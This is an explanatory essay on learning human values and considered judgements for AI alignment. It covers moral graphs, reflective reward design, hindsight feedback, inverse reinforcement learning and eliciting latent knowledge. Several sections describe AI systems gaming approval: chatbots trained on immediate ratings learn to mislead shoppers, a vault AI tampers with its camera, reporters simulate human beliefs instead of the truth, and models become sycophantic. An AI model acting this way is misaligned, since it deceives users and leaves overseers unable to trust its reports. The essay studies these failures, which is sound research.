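A change in probability shows that a reader changed her mind about a plan, but it doesn't show what she came to care about. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) collected judgements about changes in values themselves. It defines a value as a set of things that a person attends to when choosing and considers part of living well, not just a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might check whether it is open, which doesn't express a value, and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, which does.

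On their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if she no longer needs the second there once she has learned to choose by the first. She may no longer need it because the wiser value clarifies what was important about it or balances it against further concerns. The definition compares two values at a time and doesn't require an ultimate moral principle.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a chatbot might receive, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should attend to, and summarised the answers on a "values card". When participants began with a slogan, the model asked about choices they had made. The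 interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Participants each read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages, to choose the best values for a context. Each value passes part of its score along its arrows. Suppose arrows lead from values B and C to value A, and from A to value D. Counting arrows would put A first, since two lead to A and only one leads to D. Under PageRank's usual setting, a value passes on 85% of its score. B and C then score 1 each, A scores $1 + 0.85 \times 2 = 2.7$, and D scores $1 + 0.85 \times 2.7 \approx 3.3$. D comes first because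 people judged it wiser than A, which they judged wiser than B and C. A value held by few people can therefore rank first, but a single mistaken arrow near the top can also change the winner.

Klingefjord and colleagues found some evidence that expertise rises in this way. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people's judgements came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking, while its position by direct votes slightly worsened. The evidence covers only one value in one scenario, and that value appeared in only 22% of 60 conversations. Participants also liked the process, and 89% thought their own value's place was fair when shown it between one that others judged wiser and one that others judged less wise.

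An arrow in the graph looks like a judgement by people who have held both values, but most participants had not made the change themselves. They judged a story that GPT-4 had written to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by writing an equally good story for the opposite change and showing it to other participants. If majorities approved of both changes, the arrow would be evidence of how persuasive the story was rather than of which value is wiser.

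They left training a model on the graph for later work. They note that the graph may do poorly in situations very unlike those people have encountered, or where no humans have become wise. They suggest that a far more intelligent AI system might propose new values and arrows, and that people could check its reasoning. This would extend the graph only as far as people can recognise an improvement.

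### Learning from a reflective conversation

A moral graph combines many people's judgements, but a person may have her own idea of what it means for an assistant to behave respectfully. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that helps a person work out an idea like this in conversation and then turns the conversation into a reward model.

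In their example, a simulated agent moves around a grid of four orchards, each owned by a different agent, and collects apples and rubbish. The system shows the person a few varied examples of its behaviour, and she explains why each is or isn't respectful. A language model then identifies features she may be relying on and suggests others. For example, it might list whether the agent stays in its own orchard as a feature she seems to care about, and suggest whether it picks up rubbish as another. She can accept or reject these suggestions and explain the first examples again.

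The system next looks for the example it is least sure about. If $p_1$ is the probability that the language model gives to "respectful" and $p_0$ the probability it gives to "disrespectful", the uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

The uncertainty $U$ is 0.9 when the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The system asks the person to explain the most uncertain example and adds her answer to the record. The language model then judges new behaviour by reading the whole conversation, without any further training.

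*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a version of the same work, reports results for the same 30 participants. The conversation took about 16 minutes on average in the orchard study. Each participant then labelled 50 new scenarios, and the researchers used 20 of these to test how well each reward model predicted the participant's labels. The baseline was a similar language-based reward model without the reflective part of the conversation.

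| Study | Participants | With reflection | Without reflection | Small neural network trained on 30 labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect in the orchards | 21 | 68% | 59% | 59% |
| Dilemmas for a self-driving car | 9 | 65% | 53% | 79% |

The orchard figures are balanced accuracy, which gives respectful and disrespectful cases equal weight. The reflective conversation helped in both studies, although the second was small and its result only borderline significant. The conversation used only four to six examples per person, but a simple network with 30 labels did much better on the car dilemmas. A network trained on everyone's labels together scored 77% on the car dilemmas but only 48% on respect, where participants agreed less with one another.

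It is less clear why reflection helped. The conversation may have clarified participants' ideas, changed them, or just given the model more information about ideas they already had. In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect. A reward model should predict people's judgements more accurately if they have adopted features the system proposed. Participants gave all their labels after the conversation, so we cannot use the labels to separate these explanations. Having participants label some scenarios beforehand would help, as would giving some participants deliberately unhelpful suggestions.

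### Feedback after the consequences

More time or a better conversation won't help a person who lacks the relevant facts. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead showed raters what happened next before asking for feedback.

They begin with a chatbot that advises shoppers. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Buying the cheapest one that has it is worth 1 to her, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely convinces her that a certain set is 90% likely to have 8K resolution, she expects a value of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$ and will probably rate the conversation highly. If the chatbot truthfully tells her that no set qualifies, she buys nothing and expects 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the lie, even though she later finds that the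 set lacks 8K resolution and is worth −1 to her, which is worse than buying nothing.

In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s)$$

where $s$ ranges over the possible states of the world and $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the customer. The weights $b(s)$ are her beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot can influence. The weights $p(s)$ come from a *world model*, a program that simulates what would happen. If the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input, the chatbot can't raise its reward by distorting the prediction. The world model may still be inaccurate, but the chatbot has no incentive to make it more so.

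A large language model simulated the customers during training and also served as the world model. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training, while the true value to customers fell below zero. The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 real people in an online shopping task. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

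| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so nobody could have told from them which chatbot was misleading people. Thinking harder about the conversation probably wouldn't have helped the customers either, because they couldn't see the product details. This is strong evidence that a considered judgement depends on what the judge knows as well as how long she thinks. The training also seemed to have effects beyond shopping, the only domain Liang and colleagues trained on. Hindsight feedback improved scores on general tests of truthfulness, while immediate feedback slightly lowered several of them.

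Simulation could do more for the laboratory than any of the methods above. If a program could trace the intricate plan's interaction correctly, it could show the staff the result, which would let them check the plan and reject it. In these experiments, though, the simulation only had to establish whether a product had a feature or a restaurant met a request. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query may not capture complex processes with many stages. If the world model missed the interaction, it would show the staff a successful experiment, and they would approve the plan with more confidence than before. Keeping the world model independent of the planner prevents manipulation, but not this kind of error.

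### Reward models that reason before scoring

A conventional reward model outputs a score directly, but since 2025 researchers have increasingly trained reward models that first write out an analysis of the response. Blair and colleagues' 2024 system was similar in that its prompt encouraged the language model to reason step by step before deciding whether the agent had behaved as the person wanted.

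In a typical version, the model reads two responses, writes its reasoning and picks one. It receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches the recorded label and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to matches more common. Such a model can do some of the deliberation itself. It might recalculate the sample size in the plan with the misread figure, find that something is wrong and reject the plan, even if a hurried reader would accept it.

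Whether training encourages this depends on where the labels come from. Suppose that 80% of hurried readers accept plans with this kind of mistake. If developers train on those readers' labels, reasoning that finds the mistake gets an average reward of 0.2, while reasoning that overlooks it gets 0.8. Training then favours overlooking the mistake and writing a plausible justification for accepting the plan. Labels from readers who spent a day checking would have the opposite effect. Giving the reward model more time to think therefore isn't enough to make it predict considered judgements instead of initial ones.

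Developers can avoid human labels where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. They might hope that careful reasoning learned on such problems carries over to questions without an answer key. There is no answer key for what the laboratory should want, so they would still need evidence that the reasoning transfers.

### When the judgement never changes

Each of these methods tries to predict a judgement that somebody could give with more time, in a better conversation or after seeing the consequences. A learner could try to go slightly further by extending the trend in a person's judgements. If a reader's confidence in a plan falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5 as she studies it, the learner might predict that it would fall to 0.3 with another day. Developers could test such forecasts by paying a few readers to keep studying the plan.

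The same approach fails on the intricate plan. The staff's confidence stays at 0.9 throughout, so extrapolating it gives 0.9 again. This accurately predicts what the staff would say after another ten years, but it is the wrong verdict on the plan.

To reach the right verdict, the learner would have to use the reader's reversals about other plans, as in the familiarity proposal. Suppose it does and outputs 0.1. Under the loss that Evans and colleagues used, its error on this plan is $(0.9 - 0.1)^2 = 0.64$, compared with 0.16 for answering 0.5 and zero for agreeing with the staff. Training on considered judgements would therefore penalise the learner for being right. To avoid this, developers need a target other than the considered judgement, and some reason to treat the reader's reversals as corrections of mistakes rather than changes in what she wants.

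## Separating values from mistakes

A record of a reader's verdicts on plans doesn't show which verdicts were mistakes. Each verdict depends on both what she wants and how well she works out which plans would achieve it, but a learner observes only the verdict. If she accepts a flawed plan, she may have missed the flaw or may not mind it.

### The same choice from opposite motives

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer what someone wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot settle the question. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores every action by how much she wants it, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. If $\pi$ is what she does in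 every situation, then

$$p(R) = \pi$$

and the learner, who knows only $\pi$, has to find both $p$ and $R$.

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must either call or fold. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. She calls. At least three explanations fit:

| What Alice wants | Value of calling | Value of folding | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
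| To win money | 1 | −1 | Takes the option she values most |
| To let Bob win | −1 | 1 | Takes the option she values least |
| Anything at all | any | any | Calls whatever she wants |

An assistant playing the hand for her should call if she wants money and fold if she wants Bob to win. If she would call regardless of what she wanted, the assistant can't tell from her choice which she wants.

Watching Alice play more hands doesn't help, because an Alice with exactly opposite wishes who always picked the worst option for herself would act identically in every hand. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even with complete data on what a person would do in every possible situation, any reward function fits that behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Whatever the learner does on the person's behalf, there is a reward function it cannot rule out under which it loses at least half as much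 value as it possibly could.

The same problem arises without the implausible assumption that Alice always defeats her own purposes. She may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the tens. In that case she is reasoning well and calling in order to lose.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Learners usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, and

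$$K(-p, -R) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of an instruction to flip both signs. Flipping them again restores the original, so the two pairs differ in length by at most $c$. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

In another pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else, and the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. This implies that she never makes a mistake. The pair is close to the shortest possible, because any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and this one contains little else.

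The pair that people would consider right is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the right pair is longer but don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of the right pair. The result about flipped signs doesn't depend on this claim.

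People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* that observation alone cannot supply, namely beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as good reasoning. Looking at how Alice decides might help. She seems to want money if she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, but she seems to want Bob to win if she estimates it from his manner and calls when it is below 50%. This assumes that some quantity in her brain represents her chance of winning, which is hard to establish.

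### What a reversal adds

A reader's initial and considered judgements are both behaviour, so the same problem applies to them. Suppose that half of the laboratory's plans are sound and that two readers, Ana and Ben, judge them. Ana's initial judgement is wrong 30% of the time and her considered judgement 10% of the time. Ben gets worse as he tires, so he is wrong 10% of the time at first and 30% later. If each reader's early and late errors are independent, both readers change their minds on 34% of plans, half the time in each direction, so their records would look the same.

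Let $e_0$ be the error rate of initial judgements and $e_1$ that of considered ones. The share of reversals that correct a mistake is

$$\frac{e_0(1-e_1)}{e_0(1-e_1) + e_1(1-e_0)}$$

which is 79% for Ana and 21% for Ben. It exceeds one half exactly when $e_0$ is greater than $e_1$. A learner that assumes later verdicts are more accurate can therefore treat a reversal as probable evidence of an earlier error. Without that assumption, the reversal may just as well be a new error.

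The assumption still does not determine how large $e_1$ is. If the designers set it to zero, considered judgements are correct by definition, and the learner again predicts only approval.

Developers can measure both error rates when someone can establish the right answer independently. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a similar approach for rewards, using behaviour on tasks where the reward is known to learn how behaviour relates to reward. Developers could use checked plans this way in the laboratory, but they would still have to assume that the result holds for plans nobody can check.

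### Writing the bias down

Designers can also specify in advance what form people's mistakes take. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever is available soon. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of something $d$ days away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ is the strength of the tendency. With $k = 1$, she values \$100 now at 100 and \$110 tomorrow at 55, so she takes the \$100. If both offers are thirty days further off, she values them at about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the \$110, but when the thirtieth day arrives she takes the \$100.

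The researchers applied this to a simulated person choosing where to have lunch. Their program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error, and uses Bayes' rule to find which best explain the person's routes. In one test, the person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a long route to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, since the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. A program that did not model discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as chance.

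Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% also thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is hardly different from an even split. Better support came from a separate experiment, in which 120 people who had already seen evidence that the person liked the café gave the highest ratings to explanations that mentioned temptation.

The program relies on the normative assumption that discounting is a bias, but someone who prefers \$100 now might really care more about today. Agreement with human judges suggests that the program relies on the same assumptions as they do, but not that those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues wanted a standard other than human judgement.

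Steinhardt and Evans, in a forum post, consider what happens when the assumption is wrong. Suppose someone has nine days to write a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. By the sixth day, a program that assumes she is rational apart from random slips assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting never does. Wrong assumptions about what people know cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes she knew it was closed might infer that she enjoys the walk.

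A program can predict behaviour well and still make such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A program that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that correctly identifies her goal but makes a few small errors elsewhere could score lower, so developers who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would pick the wrong one.

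### Which wrong assumptions matter

Every description of human error will be wrong to some degree, so it matters which inaccuracies a learner can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of a mathematical paper, states the problem as follows. A person with the true reward $R^*$ behaves according to $g$, but the learner assumes $f$. It therefore settles on a reward $R_H$ for which

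$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The wrong assumption is harmless if the best behaviour under $R_H$ is also the best under $R^*$.

A common choice for $f$ is the Boltzmann model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options and makes better actions exponentially more likely. This assumption is harmless as long as people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often, so the learner doesn't need to know exactly how often people make mistakes. But for a very broad class of models, if the learner is wrong at all about how much a person discounts the future or what their actions lead to, it is no longer guaranteed to infer a correct reward. Restricting in advance which rewards are possible changes these results very little. The analysis is limited because it treats a slightly wrong reward the same as a disastrous one.

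*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does consider the size of the error. If a demonstrator acts on a reward close to the true one, the value she loses grows with the square of the gap between the two rewards, so halving the gap cuts the loss to a quarter. The learned reward then does about as well as the demonstrator. This is reassuring for small mistakes, but the staff's verdict on the intricate plan is completely wrong, so doing as well as they do isn't enough.

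Knowing the type of bias may not be enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour does not contain enough information to identify what would be best for her. The learner's model of the situation may also be inaccurate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats this as a further source of error, absent from the usual Bradley-Terry setting. Such errors may go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward, though not necessarily the person's real one.

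### Learning normativity

If any fixed description of human error is risky, perhaps the learner should be able to revise the description. Abram Demski asks for this, among other things, in his research agenda *Learning Normativity*, where *normativity* means correct behaviour, in roughly the sense of "should".

Demski's main analogy is learning a language. Children hear many slips and unfinished sentences, yet they learn to distinguish mistakes from correct usage. Common usage is strong evidence of what is correct but doesn't define it. Native speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is right, though not always, and the rules they can state have exceptions. Nearly everyone learns the language anyway. People could even recognise when a program trained on human text outperformed humans, for instance if its spelling were perfect.

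The analogy shows that learners can sometimes do better than their data. It is weaker support for extrapolating to cases people cannot check, because a speaker can usually recognise a spelling mistake once someone points it out.

Demski assumes that no feedback is perfect. A system could handle this partly by treating each verdict as evidence of limited strength. If a "reject" counts as 4 to 1 evidence that a plan is flawed, it raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to 80%, or from 10% to about 31%, and later evidence can outweigh it. Demski also wants feedback to be *reinterpretable*, meaning that the system can later revise its interpretation of a verdict. It might learn that a person's feedback is less reliable just before lunch, or that she sometimes uses "weird" to mean "unusual" and sometimes to mean "bad".

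To reinterpret verdicts, the system needs criteria for choosing between interpretations, and designers may get those wrong too. The system could learn the criteria instead, but the method for learning them might also be flawed, and so on without end. Demski therefore wants the system to learn at all levels at once. People can give only a little feedback about how to interpret feedback, so what the system learns at one level has to inform the others.

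The last main requirement is feedback on reasoning as well as answers. The staff may want to tell the learner that it rejected a plan for a bad reason, even though the plan deserved rejection. The learner should then avoid similar reasoning elsewhere, which ordinary Bayesian updating does not ensure. If a learner gives a probability of 0.2 to each of two manipulative hypotheses and 0.6 to an honest one, and the staff rule out one of the manipulative hypotheses, the other rises to 0.25, although the learner should now trust it less. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a follow-up, describes the aim as learning the patterns in the errors that people correct, to avoid such errors in future. This is very close to the familiarity proposal, applied to the learner's reasoning as well as to human verdicts.

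Demski sketches a design built from quantilisers, which choose at random among highly rated options instead of taking the best one. Demski acknowledges that the design does not allow feedback to be reinterpreted, because each piece of feedback has a fixed effect once it is given. A harmful initial component could also choose successors that look innocent but are dangerous, then disappear, so nobody would find and correct it. Any system of this kind would also need tools that show people its reasoning, and would have to start with a harmless enough interpretation of their feedback. Even running a harmful hypothesis to evaluate it might be dangerous.

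People may also be poor judges at the higher levels. When they discuss how to reason in general, they often overlook things that would be obvious to them in a particular case. A reader who notices that a plan has no comparison group might still endorse a rule for weighing evidence that would accept such plans. But people may not need to give feedback at every level, because a system that already has a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful might interpret the rest well enough.

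### Where a prior could come from

Demski notes that learning without perfect feedback poses no special difficulty for a Bayesian learner with the right prior. The critic in the original exchange also demanded the right prior. The mathematics above shows more specifically that this prior must cover how people make mistakes as well as what they want.

Suppose that two models of the staff's errors explain their past reversals equally well. In the first, readers miss interactions in long plans, and in the second, they are swayed by polished writing. The learner now meets a long, plainly written plan that nobody can check. The plan has, say, a 60% chance of being flawed under the first model and a 5% chance under the second. A learner that considers the models equally likely puts the chance at 32.5%. If it favours the first model by 9 to 1, its estimate is 54.5%, and if it favours the second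 by 9 to 1, 10.5%. Developers could tell the models apart by finding long, plain plans that people can check. When a feature occurs only in plans that people cannot check, the estimate depends on the learner's prior.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a working paper, states this problem in general form. It describes two worlds whose rewards differ only on a set of hard cases where human feedback is misleading, and looks for the least additional structure that would overcome the limits on learning. A familiarity score would help by marking the hard cases, but the learner would also need information about the direction of the feedback's errors. Rewarding the learner for matching people's answers can't provide that information. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that if a capable system can predict an evaluator's mistakes, its best policy under such training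 is to repeat them.

People could supply the prior as a list of assumptions they endorse, such as that verdicts improve when someone checks the sources, that polish is no evidence of soundness, and that people choose what they want more often than its opposite. The last assumption is enough to rule out the self-defeating Alice. Anyone can inspect and dispute such a list, which is a considerable advantage. But Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that people's assumptions vary. American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which choices are rational, sometimes changing their minds when someone argues with them. Psychologists also discovered many biases only recently, so any list written today is probably incomplete.

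Paul Christiano's proposal, *learning the prior*, would draw on human judgement without requiring people to write everything down. Let $z$ be a long document of background assumptions. The system searches for the $z$ that maximises

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

where $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the document, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability they would give to the known answer $y_i$ in case $x_i$ if they relied on it. People then use the best document to judge new cases, and a model learns to imitate those judgements. The aim is for people's own reasoning to govern the step from old cases to new ones, instead of whatever pattern a neural network happened to learn. In the laboratory, $z$ might contain an estimate of how often readers miss interactions in plans of a given length.

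The known answers still have to be correct, so the staff could use only plans whose verdicts they trust. People would also need AI assistance to use a document too long to read. A prior learned from people may include misconceptions they all share. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski guesses that learning the prior from people would get only "99% of the way", because people don't fully endorse their own reactions. He leaves open whether that is good enough for safety.

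Large language models may already contain much of what such a prior needs. Their training text is full of people regretting decisions, accusing each other of bias and explaining what went wrong. In it, people state many normative assumptions outright, which Armstrong and Mindermann's learner would have had no justification for taking at face value. A model might have information about hundreds of ways a research plan can mislead its readers, far more than the staff would think to list. Developers might use a short list of human assumptions to settle basic questions, such as whether checking improves a verdict, and rely on the model for the details.

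A model's assumptions are harder to inspect than a list, though, and further training may change how the model applies them. Researchers are still doing basic research on how a learner's built-in tendencies shape what it does when oversight fails or the reward is wrong, and the UK government's AI Security Institute includes this topic in its *Learning Theory* agenda. It is also unclear which concept of a mistake the model has learned. In almost all the text it has read, the mistakes people describe are ones that somebody eventually noticed. Its concept might extend to errors that nobody will ever notice, or it might cover only what people would later call a mistake.

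## Why predicting approval is not enough

A learner trained on people's verdicts could end up predicting what people approve of now, what they would approve of after deliberation, or what is good. In the first two cases, it is an *approval predictor*, a learned rule that outputs what people would say is good rather than what is good.

A learner can use cases where people deliberated to learn to predict considered approval instead of immediate approval. But it can't learn from recorded verdicts how considered approval differs from correctness, because wherever the two differ, the recorded verdict is the mistaken one.

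### Reporting the truth or simulating a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses this problem for questions that clearly have a correct answer. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. The system then searches for actions whose forecast video looks good to people. Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow and might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to forecast the video correctly. The problem is how to extract this information.

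The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about what is happening. Developers train it on simple events that people can follow from start to finish, and hope it also answers truthfully about complicated ones.

At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training perfectly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the forecast video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, they would answer as follows:

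| What happens | What a person watching believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | no | no | no |
| A thief hacks the camera and then takes it | yes | no | yes |

The training data contain no thefts that people can't detect, so both reporters have the same loss. If people sometimes mislabel what they see, the human simulator has a lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues suggest tolerating such mistakes by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better. That might make the losses equal again, but it wouldn't favour the direct translator.

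Developers could try to break the tie with better labels. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera, and the operator exploits number 9. A reporter that simulated an observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 would miss the tampering and give the wrong answer. A reporter that simulated an observer who checks all hundred would answer correctly, but it would still miss the tampering if the vault's own AI later exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows.

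AI that helps people make new discoveries would improve the labels further, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the same problem could return, because training a powerful predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than doing science that people can understand. Of the three targets, better labels move the learner from immediate approval towards considered approval, but they don't guarantee that it will learn the truth.

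### Looking inside the reporter

Developers could also penalise reporters for how they compute their answers, favouring those that rely on earlier stages of the predictor's calculation. A human simulator seems to need the finished video, while a direct translator can use earlier stages. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first makes sure that the camera will always show the diamond, and then steals it only if nobody can notice. Once the thief has dealt with the camera, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe would therefore finish earlier than an honest one.

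The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote the report, then offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. One winning proposal was to penalise a reporter if its answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first theft, half a second in the next, then a quarter, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, but the human simulator's answer changes from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there".

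Developers might look for similar jumps in verdicts on research plans. Suppose readers reject a plan with a harmful interaction among ten steps, and similar plans with twenty and forty steps, but accept one with eighty. They have more likely lost track of the interaction than found a harmless version. This approach is close to the familiarity proposal, since it extends a verdict from plans people can barely follow to plans slightly too complex for them to follow.

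It is hard to define a small change. The Alignment Research Center points out that a predictor might store its model of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then change its internal state very slightly but completely change the world it describes. The direct translator would incur the penalty for reporting that difference.

These counterexamples are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject any method if they can imagine one way it could fail, however unlikely. They find it plausible at first glance that a reporter trained on easy questions would simply translate, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case. The counterexamples do show that either kind of reporter could answer every checkable question perfectly.

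Even a direct translator might be able to report facts but not values. It could tell the laboratory's staff that the intricate plan will contaminate their samples, and they could then reject the plan. But Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to unambiguous facts and leave aside the complexity and incoherence of human values. The diamond's location affects the video in many ways, so representing it helps the predictor make accurate predictions. Whether an outcome is good may affect the data mostly through what people think and say about it. A system could then predict the data very well by representing only approval, and a reporter would have no separate representation of goodness to translate.

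### The same verdicts from two different worlds

Suppose the laboratory sorts its planner's proposals into four levels of persuasiveness. At each level, the staff deliberate about 1,000 plans that they initially approved. They reverse the following shares of their approvals:

| Level of persuasiveness | Approvals that deliberation overturns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 10% |

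Suppose independent checks show that the staff caught every bad plan at the lower three levels. The plans at level 4 are too complex to check, so the fall to 10% could mean either that the staff now miss most of the bad plans or that there are fewer bad plans.

Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that the trend continues, so 35% of the level 4 plans are bad. The staff notice 10 percentage points of these and miss the other 25. Let $H_2$ be the hypothesis that only 10% are bad and the staff notice them all. Both hypotheses predict that deliberation will overturn 10% of approvals. If they also predict the same verdict on each individual plan, then for the staff's verdicts $D$,

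$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times 1$$

The verdicts do not change the odds. If the staff deliberated about another 10,000 plans, we would know the overturned share to within about 0.6 percentage points, but the odds would stay the same. An approval predictor could predict every verdict correctly and still contain no information about which hypothesis is true.

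The staff accept 900 of the 1,000 plans in either case. Under $H_1$, 250 of those are bad, and under $H_2$ none are. What the laboratory should do therefore depends on how probable it considered $H_1$ beforehand:

| Probability of $H_1$ | Expected bad plans among the 900 | Chance that an accepted plan is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 2.8% |
| 50% | 125 | 13.9% |
| 90% | 225 | 25% |

If each good plan brings a benefit of 1 and each bad plan does 10 times as much harm, carrying out all the accepted plans produces, on average, a net gain of $875 - 250 = 625$ in the 10% case and a net loss of $1{,}250 - 775 = 475$ in the 50% case.

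The results from the lower levels make $H_1$ more plausible, but only to someone who expects bad plans to keep becoming more common as plans become more persuasive. The planner might instead have become capable enough at level 4 to write plans that are both better and more persuasive. The developers could distinguish between the hypotheses by hiding known flaws in level 4 plans. The staff would catch about 29% of the flaws under $H_1$, since $10/35 \approx 0.29$, and all of them under $H_2$. This test assumes that the planted flaws resemble the natural ones.

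### When training rewards approval

An approval predictor can be accurate on ordinary plans and still be dangerous to optimise. Suppose one candidate plan in 1,000 is bad but persuasive enough to outscore every sound plan. A planner that picks candidates at random would propose such a plan 0.1% of the time. A planner that generates 1,000 candidates and picks the highest-scoring one would propose such a plan about 63% of the time, because $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. The predictor makes the same errors in both cases, but picking the highest-scoring plan selects for them.

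Language models show a mild version of this in *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model may choose an answer that matches a user's beliefs over a truthful one. Training on human feedback can make models sycophantic (Sharma et al., 2023, cited in Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025, *MONA*), because people sometimes rate agreement above accuracy. Singhal et al. (2023) found that a model trained on a reward model of Stack Exchange users' votes learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

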